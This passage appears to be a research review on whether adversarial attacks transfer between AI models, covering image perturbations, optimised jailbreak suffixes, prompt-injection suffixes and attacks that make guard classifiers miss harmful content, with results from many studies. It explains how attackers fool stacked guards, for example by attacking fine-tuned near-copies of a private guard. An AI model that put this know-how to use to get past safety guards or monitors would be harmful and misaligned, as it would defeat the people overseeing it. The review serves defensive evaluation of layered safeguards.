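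Newer commercial models are still vulnerable. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised images against four CLIP encoders with a perturbation bound of 16/255. The images succeeded 98% of the time on OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model. On 2026 models, they succeeded 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 60% on GPT-6 Astra. At 4/255, every attack they tried was weak on the two GPT-6 models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three CLIP encoders and a bound of 16/255. Their average success rate across ten commercial models was 77%, with a range from 62% to 86%. At 8/255, it was 48% on six of the ten.

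These results qualify the scaling rule, because the attacker's method can matter as much as several doublings of T. An older method with the same three source models averaged only 36% in Nie and colleagues' test. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the algorithm from the scaling experiments succeeded 11–17% of the time on the three 2026 models. A developer therefore can't work out how exposed a model is from the number of similar public models alone.

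Nie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as guards, asking them whether images contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. Neither was among the source models. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe images before alteration and 9.1% afterwards, while Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. If both judged the same altered images, blocking every image that either one flagged would have caught at most about 10% of them, little more than GPT-5.5 caught alone.

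### A theory of joint attacks

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, develop the comparison with generalisation further. They consider untargeted attacks, so the attacker wants a high loss on the correct label. Let P(x) be the average loss that an input x causes across a whole population of models, and let x* be the input within the permitted bound for which P is highest. For the input x that the attacker actually finds,

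transferability error = P(x*) − P(x).

When the error is zero, no permitted input would transfer better, but the attack can still fail because even the best permitted input may transfer poorly. A defence can therefore succeed either by making the best input hard to find or by making it ineffective.

The paper defines diversity as the variance of the models' outputs on the same adversarial input. If the loss is the squared difference between a model's output and the correct label, then

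P(x) = (average output − correct label)² + variance of the outputs.

The paper calls the first term vulnerability. At a given level of vulnerability, more disagreement among the models raises the average loss and so lowers the transferability error. The paper therefore advises attacking models that are both easy to fool and diverse.

If any guard in a stack can block an input, an attacker must fool all of them, and a high average loss does not guarantee this. Suppose the correct label is +1 and a model errs when its output is negative. If every model outputs −1, all of them are wrong and each has a loss of 4. If half output −3 and half output +1, the average output is still −1 and the average loss doubles to 8, but half the models are right and would block the input.

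The main theorem limits how large the transferability error can be. With a probability chosen in advance,

transferability error ≤ 4R + G.

R measures how easily an input can cause a high loss on an arbitrary selection of the source models and a low loss on the rest. When R is large, an attacker can fit an input to those particular models without finding anything they have in common. R falls as the attacker adds source models and, for the networks the paper analyses, as those models get simpler. G also falls with more source models, but it rises with the statistical dependence between them, so an attacker gains little from adding near-copies of the same model.

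To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small image classifiers and used up to 18 at a time to attack a larger network. The attacks succeeded more often with more source models on all three datasets. Diversity, which they defined as variance, had little influence. It was roughly a tenth of the loss in one set of experiments and about a hundredth in another, and it sometimes fell as they added models. The experiments give stronger support for using more source models than for choosing models whose outputs disagree.

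### Whether held-out models belong to the same population

In their basic form, both theories assume that the held-out model comes from the same population as the source models, though Yao and colleagues also discuss an extension to different populations. A shared population is a reasonable assumption for the ImageNet classifiers, which learned the same task from the same pictures. It is much less reasonable for a commercial model whose parts and training data are secret.

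*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies agents that read web pages as images. Its attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder but 39–52% of the time on three other encoders, one of them a close relative of CLIP. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded 13% or 16% of the time with one source model, 41% with two and 45% with four. By the scaling rule, going from two to four should have added as much as going from one to two. The paper presents these figures as rough and descriptive, but they fit the idea that adding source models from a similar population soon stops helping against a model outside it.

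Zhao and colleagues added two models from outside the CLIP family, and attack success rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. The number of source models also grew from four to six, so the added variety may not explain all of the improvement.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* includes a test on ten classifiers that shared an architecture and training data and differed only in their random initialisation. Attacks built against seven of them transferred no better than attacks built against one. Attacks on the input images already worked nearly as well on held-out models as on the source models, which left little room for improvement, so the result contradicts the scaling rule less sharply than it seems to.

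An attacker trying to fool an unknown guard does best with source models that resemble it, and needs a varied set when they don't know which base model it came from. Public guards are built from a few families of base model, so a handful of downloaded models can represent many of them. A private guard built from a private base model is harder to represent.

### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

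*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest failure of joint attacks. The researchers wanted images that would make a model give harmful answers to many different requests. They used more than 40 open models that accept images, including 18 they built by combining various encoders and language models. Each attack adjusted an image to make the source models more likely to give harmful answers to a set of harmful prompts. Claude 3 Opus then scored the answers to new prompts for how harmful and useful they were.

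Images built against a single model always worked on that model but never on another, even one that shared its encoder or language model. The researchers then built joint attacks on three groups of eight models. Every image jailbroke all eight models in its group but none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. Under the scaling rule, eight source models are halfway from one to 64, measured in doublings, so having too few source models is a poor explanation for the complete lack of transfer.

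Transfer appeared only between near-copies. The researchers trained four models from the same starting weights, one on a basic dataset and three on that dataset plus extra material. An image optimised against the first model scored about 87.5% on it and 40–60% on the other three, which had scored about 15% before the attack. Transfer also weakened as a single model continued training. An image optimised after one pass through the training data scored about 40% after three passes, compared with roughly 30% with no attack. A joint attack on eight near-copies came close to the maximum score on most related models left out of the optimisation. It failed completely on one with a seemingly small difference in training: its projector had first trained alone and only later with the language model.

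Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images give an attacker too much freedom. Their images had 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or nearly 800,000 numbers to adjust. An attacker can therefore make one image that works against eight models by exploiting a different weakness in each, without needing one they share. In the terms of the ICML theory, R would still be large with eight source models.

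Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute an earlier report by Niu and colleagues that images built against three models transferred to four others. Niu and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense, and did not report how often the models complied without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave one of those models the published example prompt without an image, it produced nearly the same harmful answer.

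Later work has partly overturned the negative result. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports image jailbreaks that transfer, and attributes earlier failures to overfitting to one source model. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports average success rates of 17–35% on three commercial models from 2024. High baselines make some results hard to interpret. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a success rate of 60% for its altered images, but 45% for the same images without the alteration. Image jailbreaks can transfer, but less reliably than attacks that change what a model recognises in an image.

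### Why the two kinds of attack differ

Shared encoders explain part of the difference. Of the open models listed in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same version of the CLIP encoder, BLIP-2 uses a relative of it, and Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL have their own encoders. An attack that makes CLIP represent a dog as a cat is more likely to work on any model that uses CLIP. But shared encoders can't be the whole explanation, since Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer even between models with the same encoder.

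Transfer also depends on the attacker's aim. To change a model's description of an image, the attacker can make the encoder's output resemble its output for an ordinary picture of, say, a cat. Every projector has learned to translate that output correctly, so the language model describes a cat. A jailbreak image has to make the language model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and no ordinary picture does that. The attack may therefore push the encoder towards unusual outputs that work with only one particular projector.

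*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, which Schaeffer also co-wrote, supports this account. It compared different models' projector outputs for the same pictures and found that no two models had similar outputs. Attacks did transfer when they bypassed the projector and were optimised on the numbers that enter the language model. Text jailbreaks also transferred between models from the same collection, in some cases working on every attempt, so the models were not simply hard to jailbreak.

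A guard's task is closer to describing a picture than to answering a harmful request. An attacker only has to make the guard mistake the picture for something harmless, as happened in the moderation test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. That is enough to post a violent picture on a filtered website. It is less useful for getting a language model's help with a harmful image, because the protected model must still read the image correctly. None of these experiments measured how often an altered image fools the guard but not the protected model.

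### Attacking the whole stack

The third premise in the case for stacking is that an attacker cannot readily find an input that passes every guard. This premise is weakest when the guards' weights are public, because the attacker can then use each guard as a source model and doesn't need the attack to transfer. Each additional guard adds another term to the joint objective. Schaeffer and colleagues produced images that defeated every member of a group of eight models, three times out of three, in about as many steps as they needed for one model. Each step requires more computation with eight models, but the increase is roughly proportional to their number. If guards failed independently, the attacker's difficulty would instead multiply with each one added, and only one attack in 100 million would pass eight guards that each missed 10% of attacks.

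Whether the premise holds for private guards depends on how closely the attacker's source models resemble them. The jailbreak experiments suggest that even small differences in training can protect a model, but the description experiments show that secrecy alone may not. A guard fine-tuned from a public base model and kept private may still be vulnerable, because an attacker can fine-tune the same base several times and attack the copies jointly. Eight near-copies were enough for strong transfer in most of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests.

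All of this evidence comes from images, where an attacker can make hundreds of thousands of tiny adjustments that text does not allow.

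## Text attacks, from word changes to jailbreaks of language models

Guard models mostly take text as input, and researchers had shown by 2019 that attacks on text classifiers transfer. Researchers disagree more about whether jailbreaks transfer, because two well-known studies of the same attack reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### How text differs from images

Most image attacks take many small steps. At each step, the attacker moves the image slightly in the direction given by the gradient and trims any change that exceeds the permitted bound (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*). This works because a pixel can take almost any value.

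Text doesn't allow small steps. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient shows how the loss would change if an embedding moved slightly, but an attacker who types text can only jump from one token's embedding to another's. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, estimate the effect of a jump as

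change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g,

where e is the embedding of the current token, e′ is the embedding of a possible replacement and g is the gradient at e. The formula assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from one token to the other. Suppose the loss falls by 2 per unit of distance near the current token, and the replacement is 3 units away. The formula predicts a fall of 6, but the loss might stop falling after half a unit and then rise. The gradient only suggests which replacements are worth trying, and the attacker has to run the model to find out whether they work.

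The altered text must also keep its meaning, and text has no equivalent of the bound ε on changes to an image. Adding just the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, even though a complete rewrite can preserve it. Researchers who swap words therefore rely on rules, such as allowing only dictionary synonyms that are the same part of speech. These rules are unreliable. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) includes an altered news report in which President Bush has become "Chairman Bush".

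Attackers of language models can avoid this problem by leaving the request unchanged and adding text to it. They can also rewrite the whole request in fluent language, which gives them more freedom but may change what they are asking for.

### Universal and transferable attacks

A universal attack works on many requests to one model, while a transferable attack works on many models. An attack can have either property without the other. For example, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) optimised one suffix, a string added to the end of a request, against Google's Gemma 2 2B using 22 harmful requests. The suffix succeeded on 45.5% of those requests and 31.8% of 22 new ones, so it was fairly universal. But on the original requests it succeeded only 9.1% of the time on an older Gemma model of similar size, and never on the larger Gemma 2 9B.

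Papers use "universal" and "transfer" inconsistently. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) mainly shows that attacks fail to transfer between models, though many of its attacks did work on new requests to the same model.

When guards are layered, transfer determines whether an attack built against one guard also passes the others, and universality determines how many harmful requests the attack can get through.

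### Early evidence from text classifiers

Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers, which are short strings that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input. Adding three words to positive film reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. To test transfer, they used classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built one-word triggers against two such classifiers jointly and held out a third, which had the same architecture as one of the first two but different embeddings.

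| Correct label | Fall in accuracy, source models | Fall in accuracy, held-out model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Follows | 89 and 89 points | 90 points |
| Neither | 81 and 64 points | 64 points |
| Contradicts | 8 and 18 points | 19 points |

The triggers reduced the held-out model's accuracy about as much as the source models'. Wallace and colleagues traced this to the training data, which all three models shared. People who wrote contradicting sentences for the dataset often used words such as "nobody", and the classifiers learned to treat those words as signs of contradiction. Adding the words most strongly associated with contradiction, without any optimisation, reduced one classifier's accuracy on sentences that did follow from the premise to between 1% and 4%. This is a clear case of the shared fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described in images.

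Transfer was weaker in a harder task, where the trigger had to make a model give a specific wrong phrase as its answer to questions about a passage. For questions beginning with "who", a trigger built against one model succeeded 48% of the time on that model and 4–22% of the time on three held-out models. The researchers then built triggers against two copies of the source model. Success on the held-out models rose in seven of nine comparisons, even though the two copies differed only in their random starting weights.

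Yuan and colleagues asked which differences between classifiers reduce transfer. They trained 63 classifiers to sort news stories by topic or film reviews by sentiment, and attacked them by replacing words with synonyms. For each source model, they took 500 inputs that had fooled it and tested them on the others, which gives a transfer rate in the sense used here. Some classifiers are easy to fool whatever the source, so for each held-out model they also measured a baseline, the transfer rate from a copy with the same design but different starting weights. They then changed one property of the source model at a time and recorded how far the transfer rate fell below that baseline.

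| Property that differed | Fall on news stories | Fall on film reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| How the model splits text into units | 28.6 points | 28.5 points |
| Architecture | 19.7 points | 14.5 points |
| Type of word embedding | 8.5 points | 11.4 points |
| Number of layers | 6.6 points | 4.5 points |

The order was the same with a second attack algorithm, but the drops were only 1–5 points. The protection a different design gives therefore depends heavily on the attack.

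Tokenization may matter less for today's guards than the table suggests. Yuan and colleagues compared models that read whole words, parts of words and single characters. Guards built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen all read parts of words, although their vocabularies differ.

Transfer also depended on which kind of model the attack was built against. On news stories, attacks built against LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence, fooled models in the BERT family 19% of the time, while attacks built against BERT models fooled LSTMs 36% of the time. BERT models are an early form of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT models spread their attention over more of the words in a text, so changing a few words affects them less. If the same holds for guards, the rate at which they miss transferred attacks could depend greatly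 on which guard the attacker can inspect.

The researchers also tested whether attacks transfer better when built against a group of source models instead of a single one. A search algorithm picked small groups using the measured transfer rates, and a senior researcher picked others by hand. Attacks built against groups transferred better than those built against single models, and the algorithm's groups usually beat the researcher's. Attacks built against some groups also transferred better than those built against a copy of the held-out model's design. The gains slowed once a group had more than six members, much as the scaling rule for images predicts.

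Yuan and colleagues derived a fixed list of word replacements from one of the six-model groups. On news stories, the list fooled the 63 classifiers 69.0% of the time without querying them. An attack that queried each classifier about 176 times per story succeeded 69.1% of the time. Both attacks did much worse on the BERT family, where the list succeeded 33.0% of the time. The replaced words and their synonyms had different statistical associations with the labels in the training data, so shared data again seems to explain much of the transfer.

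All of these classifiers were trained on the same dataset as their source models, so the results are most relevant to guards with overlapping training data.

### The dispute over optimised suffixes

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied universal triggers to chat models. They used a gradient-guided search to find a suffix, usually gibberish, that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. A suffix optimised on 25 requests to Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, worked on 98% of 100 new requests. A suffix optimised the same way on Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained more thoroughly to refuse, worked on 84%.

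They then optimised suffixes jointly against two sizes of Vicuna, and in one case also against two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes built against Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
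| One suffix built against Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The widely quoted figures come from the bottom row, where a request counts as a success if any of the four suffixes worked. The paper's text gives slightly higher numbers for the two GPT models, 87.9% and 53.6%. No single short suffix succeeded on more than half of the requests to any commercial model. The test for PaLM 2 was even more lenient, because the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any complied.

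Adding the Guanaco models seems to have greatly increased attack success on Claude 1 and slightly reduced it on GPT-4. The search could also overfit to the source models. In the four-model run, success on held-out models rose during the first half and then began to fall, even though the suffix's fit to the source models was still improving slightly.

Meade and colleagues tested transfer on 13 open models. They repeated the search with three of the same groups of source models, made three suffixes for each group, and measured how many percentage points each suffix added to the success rate of the plain requests. Some suffixes transferred to Guanaco 7B and MPT 7B. On average, the suffixes added nothing on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or one version of Starling 7B.

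Transfer was weakest to models with preference training, which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model standing in for them, rate more highly. Most of the other models had only been trained to imitate example answers. Transfer also failed on some models without preference training, such as OpenChat 3.5 7B. Preference-trained models were hard to jailbreak even directly, and suffixes optimised against Llama 2 13B itself added an average of only 4 points. Optimising suffixes against preference-trained models didn't improve transfer either, and suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

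To compare the two kinds of training, Meade and colleagues trained an untuned Llama 2 7B to imitate the answers of the preference-trained version. Without an attack, the imitator gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests across five test sets, compared with 1.0% for the preference-trained Starling model. But the search found working suffixes for the imitator faster and more often than for either Starling or the Llama 2 model it had imitated. A model can therefore learn to refuse ordinary harmful requests without becoming much harder to attack.

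This might also apply to guards, since many of them learn from labelled examples too. The comparison is only suggestive, because guards output verdicts rather than answers and Meade and colleagues did not attack any guards.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of held-out models explains part of the gap. Zou and colleagues' most striking result was on GPT-3.5, and their source model, Vicuna, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. They suggest this as a reason for the higher transfer to GPT models, which is consistent with Angell and colleagues' later finding that imitation increases transfer. Meade and colleagues also got suffixes to transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Preference training can't fully explain resistance, since GPT-3.5 had been through it too.

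Results from attacks on commercial services are also hard to interpret because companies change their models and filters without announcing it. A failed attack may mean that the model resisted it, that a separate guard caught it, or that the company had already patched the weakness it targeted.

Another part of the difference between the studies comes from the judge, the method of deciding whether an answer counts as harmful. According to Meade and colleagues, the earlier study searched each answer for phrases typical of refusals and counted a success if it found none. This check counts nonsense and evasive answers as successful jailbreaks. It can also miss real jailbreaks, because the list includes the word "illegal", which a harmful answer might contain. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge instead.

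The Gemma experiment described earlier scored the same answers both ways, using as its stricter judge a classifier from the HarmBench project.

| Where the suffix was tested | Success by phrase check | Success by HarmBench classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B, requests used in the search | 95.5% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, new requests | 63.6% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 22.7% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.5% | 0.0% |

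Each test used only 22 requests, so these rates are imprecise, but the phrase check consistently gave success rates at least twice as high. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) also warns that weak judges substantially overestimate transfer.

A guard can misjudge answers too. The Llama Guard models in Young's tests missed most harmful prompts, and if Llama Guard also misses many harmful answers, Meade and colleagues underestimated their rates. They also generated at most 64 tokens of each answer and did not check whether the answers were useful.

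The two studies also summarised their results differently. Zou and colleagues emphasised the best result from several suffixes, while Meade and colleagues averaged over three. If three suffixes succeed on 60%, 0% and 0% of requests, the average is 20%, but an attacker who can try all three succeeds on 60%. The average better shows whether the method works reliably, but the best result is more relevant to a developer whose attackers can easily try again.

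The findings are therefore less contradictory than the titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the original results when they copied the original set-up, including the phrase check, and they don't claim that no suffix transfers to preference-trained models. But their evidence undermines the idea that anyone who runs the search will get a suffix that works on most other models.

### Measurements since 2025

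Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, reduced the role of luck by making 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models. They judged the results with a Llama 3 model that agreed with human raters 98.65% of the time. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes. Some suffixes worked on many requests, while others failed on the request they were built for but worked on different ones. Suffixes built against Llama 3.2 1B, which was harder to jailbreak than Qwen 2.5 3B, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama.

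To explain these differences, they used a model's refusal direction, r, which is its average activation on harmful prompts minus its average activation on harmless ones. If a is the activation for a request alone and a′ is the activation once the suffix is added, then

push = a · r − a′ · r.

The push measures how far the suffix moves the model away from its internal signal for harm. Suffixes with a larger push transferred more often, and requests that produced a weak signal to begin with were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one accounted for less than 5% of the variation in every model.

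Katzir and Elovici similarly found that some images are easy to push over the decision boundary in many models. However, Ball and colleagues tested only chat models, not guards.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) also found that some jailbreak suffixes are much more universal than others. It reports that the most universal ones dominate the model's processing just before it starts to answer. Suppressing this effect at least halved the attacks' success and did little damage to the model's usefulness.

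More recent transfer rates vary widely with the held-out model. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) built suffix attacks against 20 models, then tested five of those models, each on the attacks built against the other 19. Undefended Mistral 7B complied with 36% of them. With a different set of requests and five source models, the rate was 11.8% on Mistral and 5.3% across all five tested models. Within a model family, more similar models shared more attacks (correlation 0.91), but between families the correlation was weakly negative (−0.34). Similarity may therefore be a poor way to choose between guards from different families.

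*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) measured how well prompt injections transfer to commercial models from 2025. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, so the aim differs from a jailbreak's. The researchers optimised suffixes against Qwen3 4B and tested the commercial models on cases where the attack had worked on Qwen3 4B.

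| Held-out model | Success |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3 235B | 24–30% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | about 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–8% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% |

These results support Meade and colleagues' view of suffixes, although transfer within the Qwen family was better than they found within Llama 2. The test used only one small source model, so a joint attack on several models might work better. Even a rate of 1% or 2% can matter if an attacker can try hundreds of suffixes.

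### Gibberish and fluent attacks

A filter can easily spot a suffix of random-looking tokens, without understanding the request, because a language model assigns such text very low probability. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can detect the ungrammatical triggers of earlier work, and gives this as a reason to seek natural-sounding ones. In a layered system, a probability filter could stop gibberish that passes every other guard, but it would help little against an attack in ordinary prose.

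Attacks that use fluent text can transfer too. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) built natural-sounding triggers against an LSTM. The triggers reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier trained on the same film reviews by 14–51%. They also reduced the accuracy of another LSTM, trained on a different collection of reviews, by 18–34%, which suggests that attacks can transfer between text classifiers without identical training data.

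Fluent jailbreaks probably transfer better than gibberish ones, because capable models interpret a fluent prompt in roughly the same way, however they split it into tokens. If the prompt works by making a harmful request look legitimate, it may mislead another model in the same way. A gibberish suffix depends more on the source model's own embeddings and activations. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁰ possible values, so a search can find one that exploits quirks no other model shares. An attacker who can adjust the 800,000 numbers in an image still has far more freedom, which may be why some suffixes transferred but Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images did not.

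There is less direct evidence, because none of these studies built fluent and gibberish jailbreaks against the same source models and compared them on the same held-out models with the same judge. Zou and colleagues report that when one of them spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, the model complied with nearly all of them. But the reworded requests still included the suffix, and the person rewording them could see GPT-3.5's responses, so this did not test transfer.

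Wertheizer and colleagues provide an indirect comparison. Their defence trains a model to represent harmful requests differently from another model, to break the similarity that they think suffixes exploit. They then attacked the defended models directly. On Llama 3 8B, an attack that reframes requests in fluent language succeeded 42% of the time, down from 50% before the defence. They suggest that an attack that changes a request's apparent meaning can avoid the part of the model that the defence alters. However, the defence greatly reduced the success of another attack that also rewrites requests fluently. Fluent attacks evidently work in different ways, so a guard that stops one may miss another.

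## Transfer from one guard model to another

Few researchers have built an attack against one model and then tested it on a separate guard, and their results range from almost no transfer to about 82%. Shi, Yin and colleagues (*The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, 2026) altered harmless images so that guards would flag them. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, 2025) altered text to fool classifiers of abusive language, then tested it on Llama Guard 2. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (*Less Diverse, Less Safe*, 2026) generated prompts against the chat model Llama 3.1 8B, and these prompts passed four guards about 82% of the time on average.

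| Source model | Held-out guard | Error caused | Success on source | Success on held-out guard |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| One of four image guards | The other three | False alarm | 75.6–85.9% | 0.7–3.7% |
| BERT or RoBERTa, internet comments | Llama Guard 2 | Mostly false alarms | 32.6–67.9% | 1.8–3.1% |
| BERT or RoBERTa, statements about minorities | Llama Guard 2 | Both errors | 60.8–69.1% | 8.3–14.6% |
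| Llama 3.1 8B | Four guards | Missed harm | Source is not a guard | About 82% |

The attacks changed different things and aimed to cause different errors, which probably explains much of the spread in transfer rates. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how similar the guards are.

### False alarms in image guards

Shi and colleagues tested four guards that read an image together with a text request: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. They changed each colour value in everyday photographs by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale and paired each photograph with harmless requests, such as a question about what it showed. The attack succeeded if the guard classified the request as unsafe. Images altered to attack Llama Guard 3 Vision succeeded against LLaVA-Guard 0.9% of the time and against Qwen-Guard 3.7% of the time.

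Shi and colleagues attribute the low transfer to the guards' different image encoders. Their attack changes how one guard's encoder represents a picture, and another encoder may represent the same picture quite differently. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing guards that share an encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder, so a shared encoder might not have increased transfer much.

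The attack was also not designed to transfer. Shi and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants to disrupt a rival's service without setting off their own guard, so low transfer is an advantage. Nie and colleagues wanted transfer and achieved it when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 acted as image guards. A transfer rate below 4% for one attack on one source model is therefore weak evidence that image guards share few weaknesses.

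Layered guards are meant to keep harmful content from getting through, and low transfer makes it harder to fool all of them. But an attacker who wants harmless requests refused has to fool only one guard. If a developer stacked all four image guards, an image built to cause a false alarm in one of them could get a user's request refused, even if it fooled none of the others.

### Word changes that fool toxicity classifiers

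Furniturewala and Zubiaga's experiment is more relevant to stacking, because some of their attacks made a guard miss harmful text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, to recognise toxic language. They trained one version of each on Jigsaw, a collection of internet comments, and another on ToxiGen, a set of statements about 13 minority groups generated by GPT-3. They then used each classifier's gradients to replace words in 7,400 texts, and gave Llama Guard 2 the altered texts that fooled that classifier. An attack transferred if the guard judged the original text correctly but misjudged the altered one.

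The attack worked in both directions, making toxic text look harmless and harmless text look toxic. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw texts were toxic, so most successful attacks on that dataset caused false alarms. Like the image results, the 1.8–3.1% transfer rate for Jigsaw is therefore weak evidence of how often transferred attacks make a guard model miss harmful content.

Transfer was much higher among toxic texts alone. Of the toxic ToxiGen statements that Llama Guard 2 had originally caught, it missed 31% after RoBERTa's alterations and 42% after BERT's. The figures for Jigsaw were 19% and 26%, but they are based on fewer than 40 comments, because Llama Guard 2 had originally caught only about 6.5% of the toxic ones.

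Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that transfer depends on the dataset, not the architecture. Llama Guard 2 follows a policy that lists categories of harm. ToxiGen's statements fall under its hate category, while much of Jigsaw is merely rude, which the policy allows. A guard's policy certainly affects these figures, since an attack can't transfer to a guard that already allowed the text. But architecture may matter too, since on both datasets attacks built against BERT transferred about 1.7 times as often as those built against RoBERTa. The experiment had only one held-out guard, so it can't show how much the guard's own architecture matters.

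They call the transfer negligible, a description that fits the overall rates better than the 31–42% for toxic ToxiGen statements. Still, attacking Llama Guard 2 directly was far more effective, succeeding on 80.45% of 2,000 ToxiGen texts, compared with 8–15% for transferred attacks.

Part of that 8–15% may have nothing to do with the source model, because any rewording can change a verdict when the guard's confidence is low. On the ToxiGen texts altered to fool BERT, Llama Guard 2's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 60.6%. This is less than the transfer rate implies, because the alterations also corrected some of the guard's wrong verdicts. The transfer test had no control that replaced the same number of words with random synonyms, which would have shown how many verdicts change without an attack.

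The paper also suggests why many of the alterations failed to transfer. The researchers switched off attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between words, to find out which ones the attack relied on. The most important head was in layer 9 of 12 in BERT, layer 6 of 12 in RoBERTa and layer 1 of 32 in Llama Guard 2. Switching off the Llama Guard 2 head raised that model's accuracy from 3.3% to 40.6% on texts that had fooled it. If attacks on these models exploit such different parts, there is no particular reason to expect an alteration fitted to one model to work on another.

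### Carried-over changes and shared blind spots

An attack can pass a held-out guard because the guard shares a weakness that the attacker found in the source model. It can also pass because the guard never learned to recognise that kind of request, in which case the attacker didn't need a source model at all. Both look like transfer if a paper reports only the success rate on the held-out guard. Separating them requires a comparison:

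carried-over effect = miss rate with the optimised change − miss rate with a similar change made without a source model

Suppose a guard misses 10% of harmful requests in plain language, 60% when an attacker rewrites them as fiction, and 65% when the attacker also optimises the rewriting against another guard. The attack success rate is 65%, mostly because the guard often misses harmful requests written as fiction. The optimisation added only 5 percentage points.

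Choosing guards that differ internally, or keeping them private, may prevent a change that fools one guard from fooling the others. Neither measure helps much with a blind spot that most guards share, because an attacker can find it by sending text to any of them, or by guessing. To fix a shared blind spot, the developer has to train at least one guard to recognise the content the others miss.

Blind spots in the guards probably explain much of the 82% result. The attacker developed the prompts against a chat model, so they were not fitted to any guard's weaknesses. Two of the four guards were Llama Guards and two were OpenAI moderation services. The highest pass rate was on one of the OpenAI services, which is hard to explain by a base model shared with the chat model.

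Young offers clearer evidence of blind spots, because the study did not optimise its prompts against any guard. It included 28 newly written requests that presented harmful aims as ordinary corporate work, and the guards misjudged 96.8% of them on average. Llama Guard 3 1B did best, catching 7 of the 28, and those 7 make up nearly all of the correct verdicts in the average. Combining all the guards in that average and blocking a request if any one flagged it would have stopped at most 9 of the 28. About a tenth of the errors seem to have been outputs with no clear verdict, so treating those outputs as blocks would have stopped more requests.

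The same pattern appears across Young's whole test, where at least seven of the ten guards misjudged each of 291 prompts, most of them role-play jailbreaks and requests framed as research. If the guards had kept their individual miss rates but erred independently, there would have been only about 140 such prompts. The errors overlapped this much even though the guards came from six developers and one community project.

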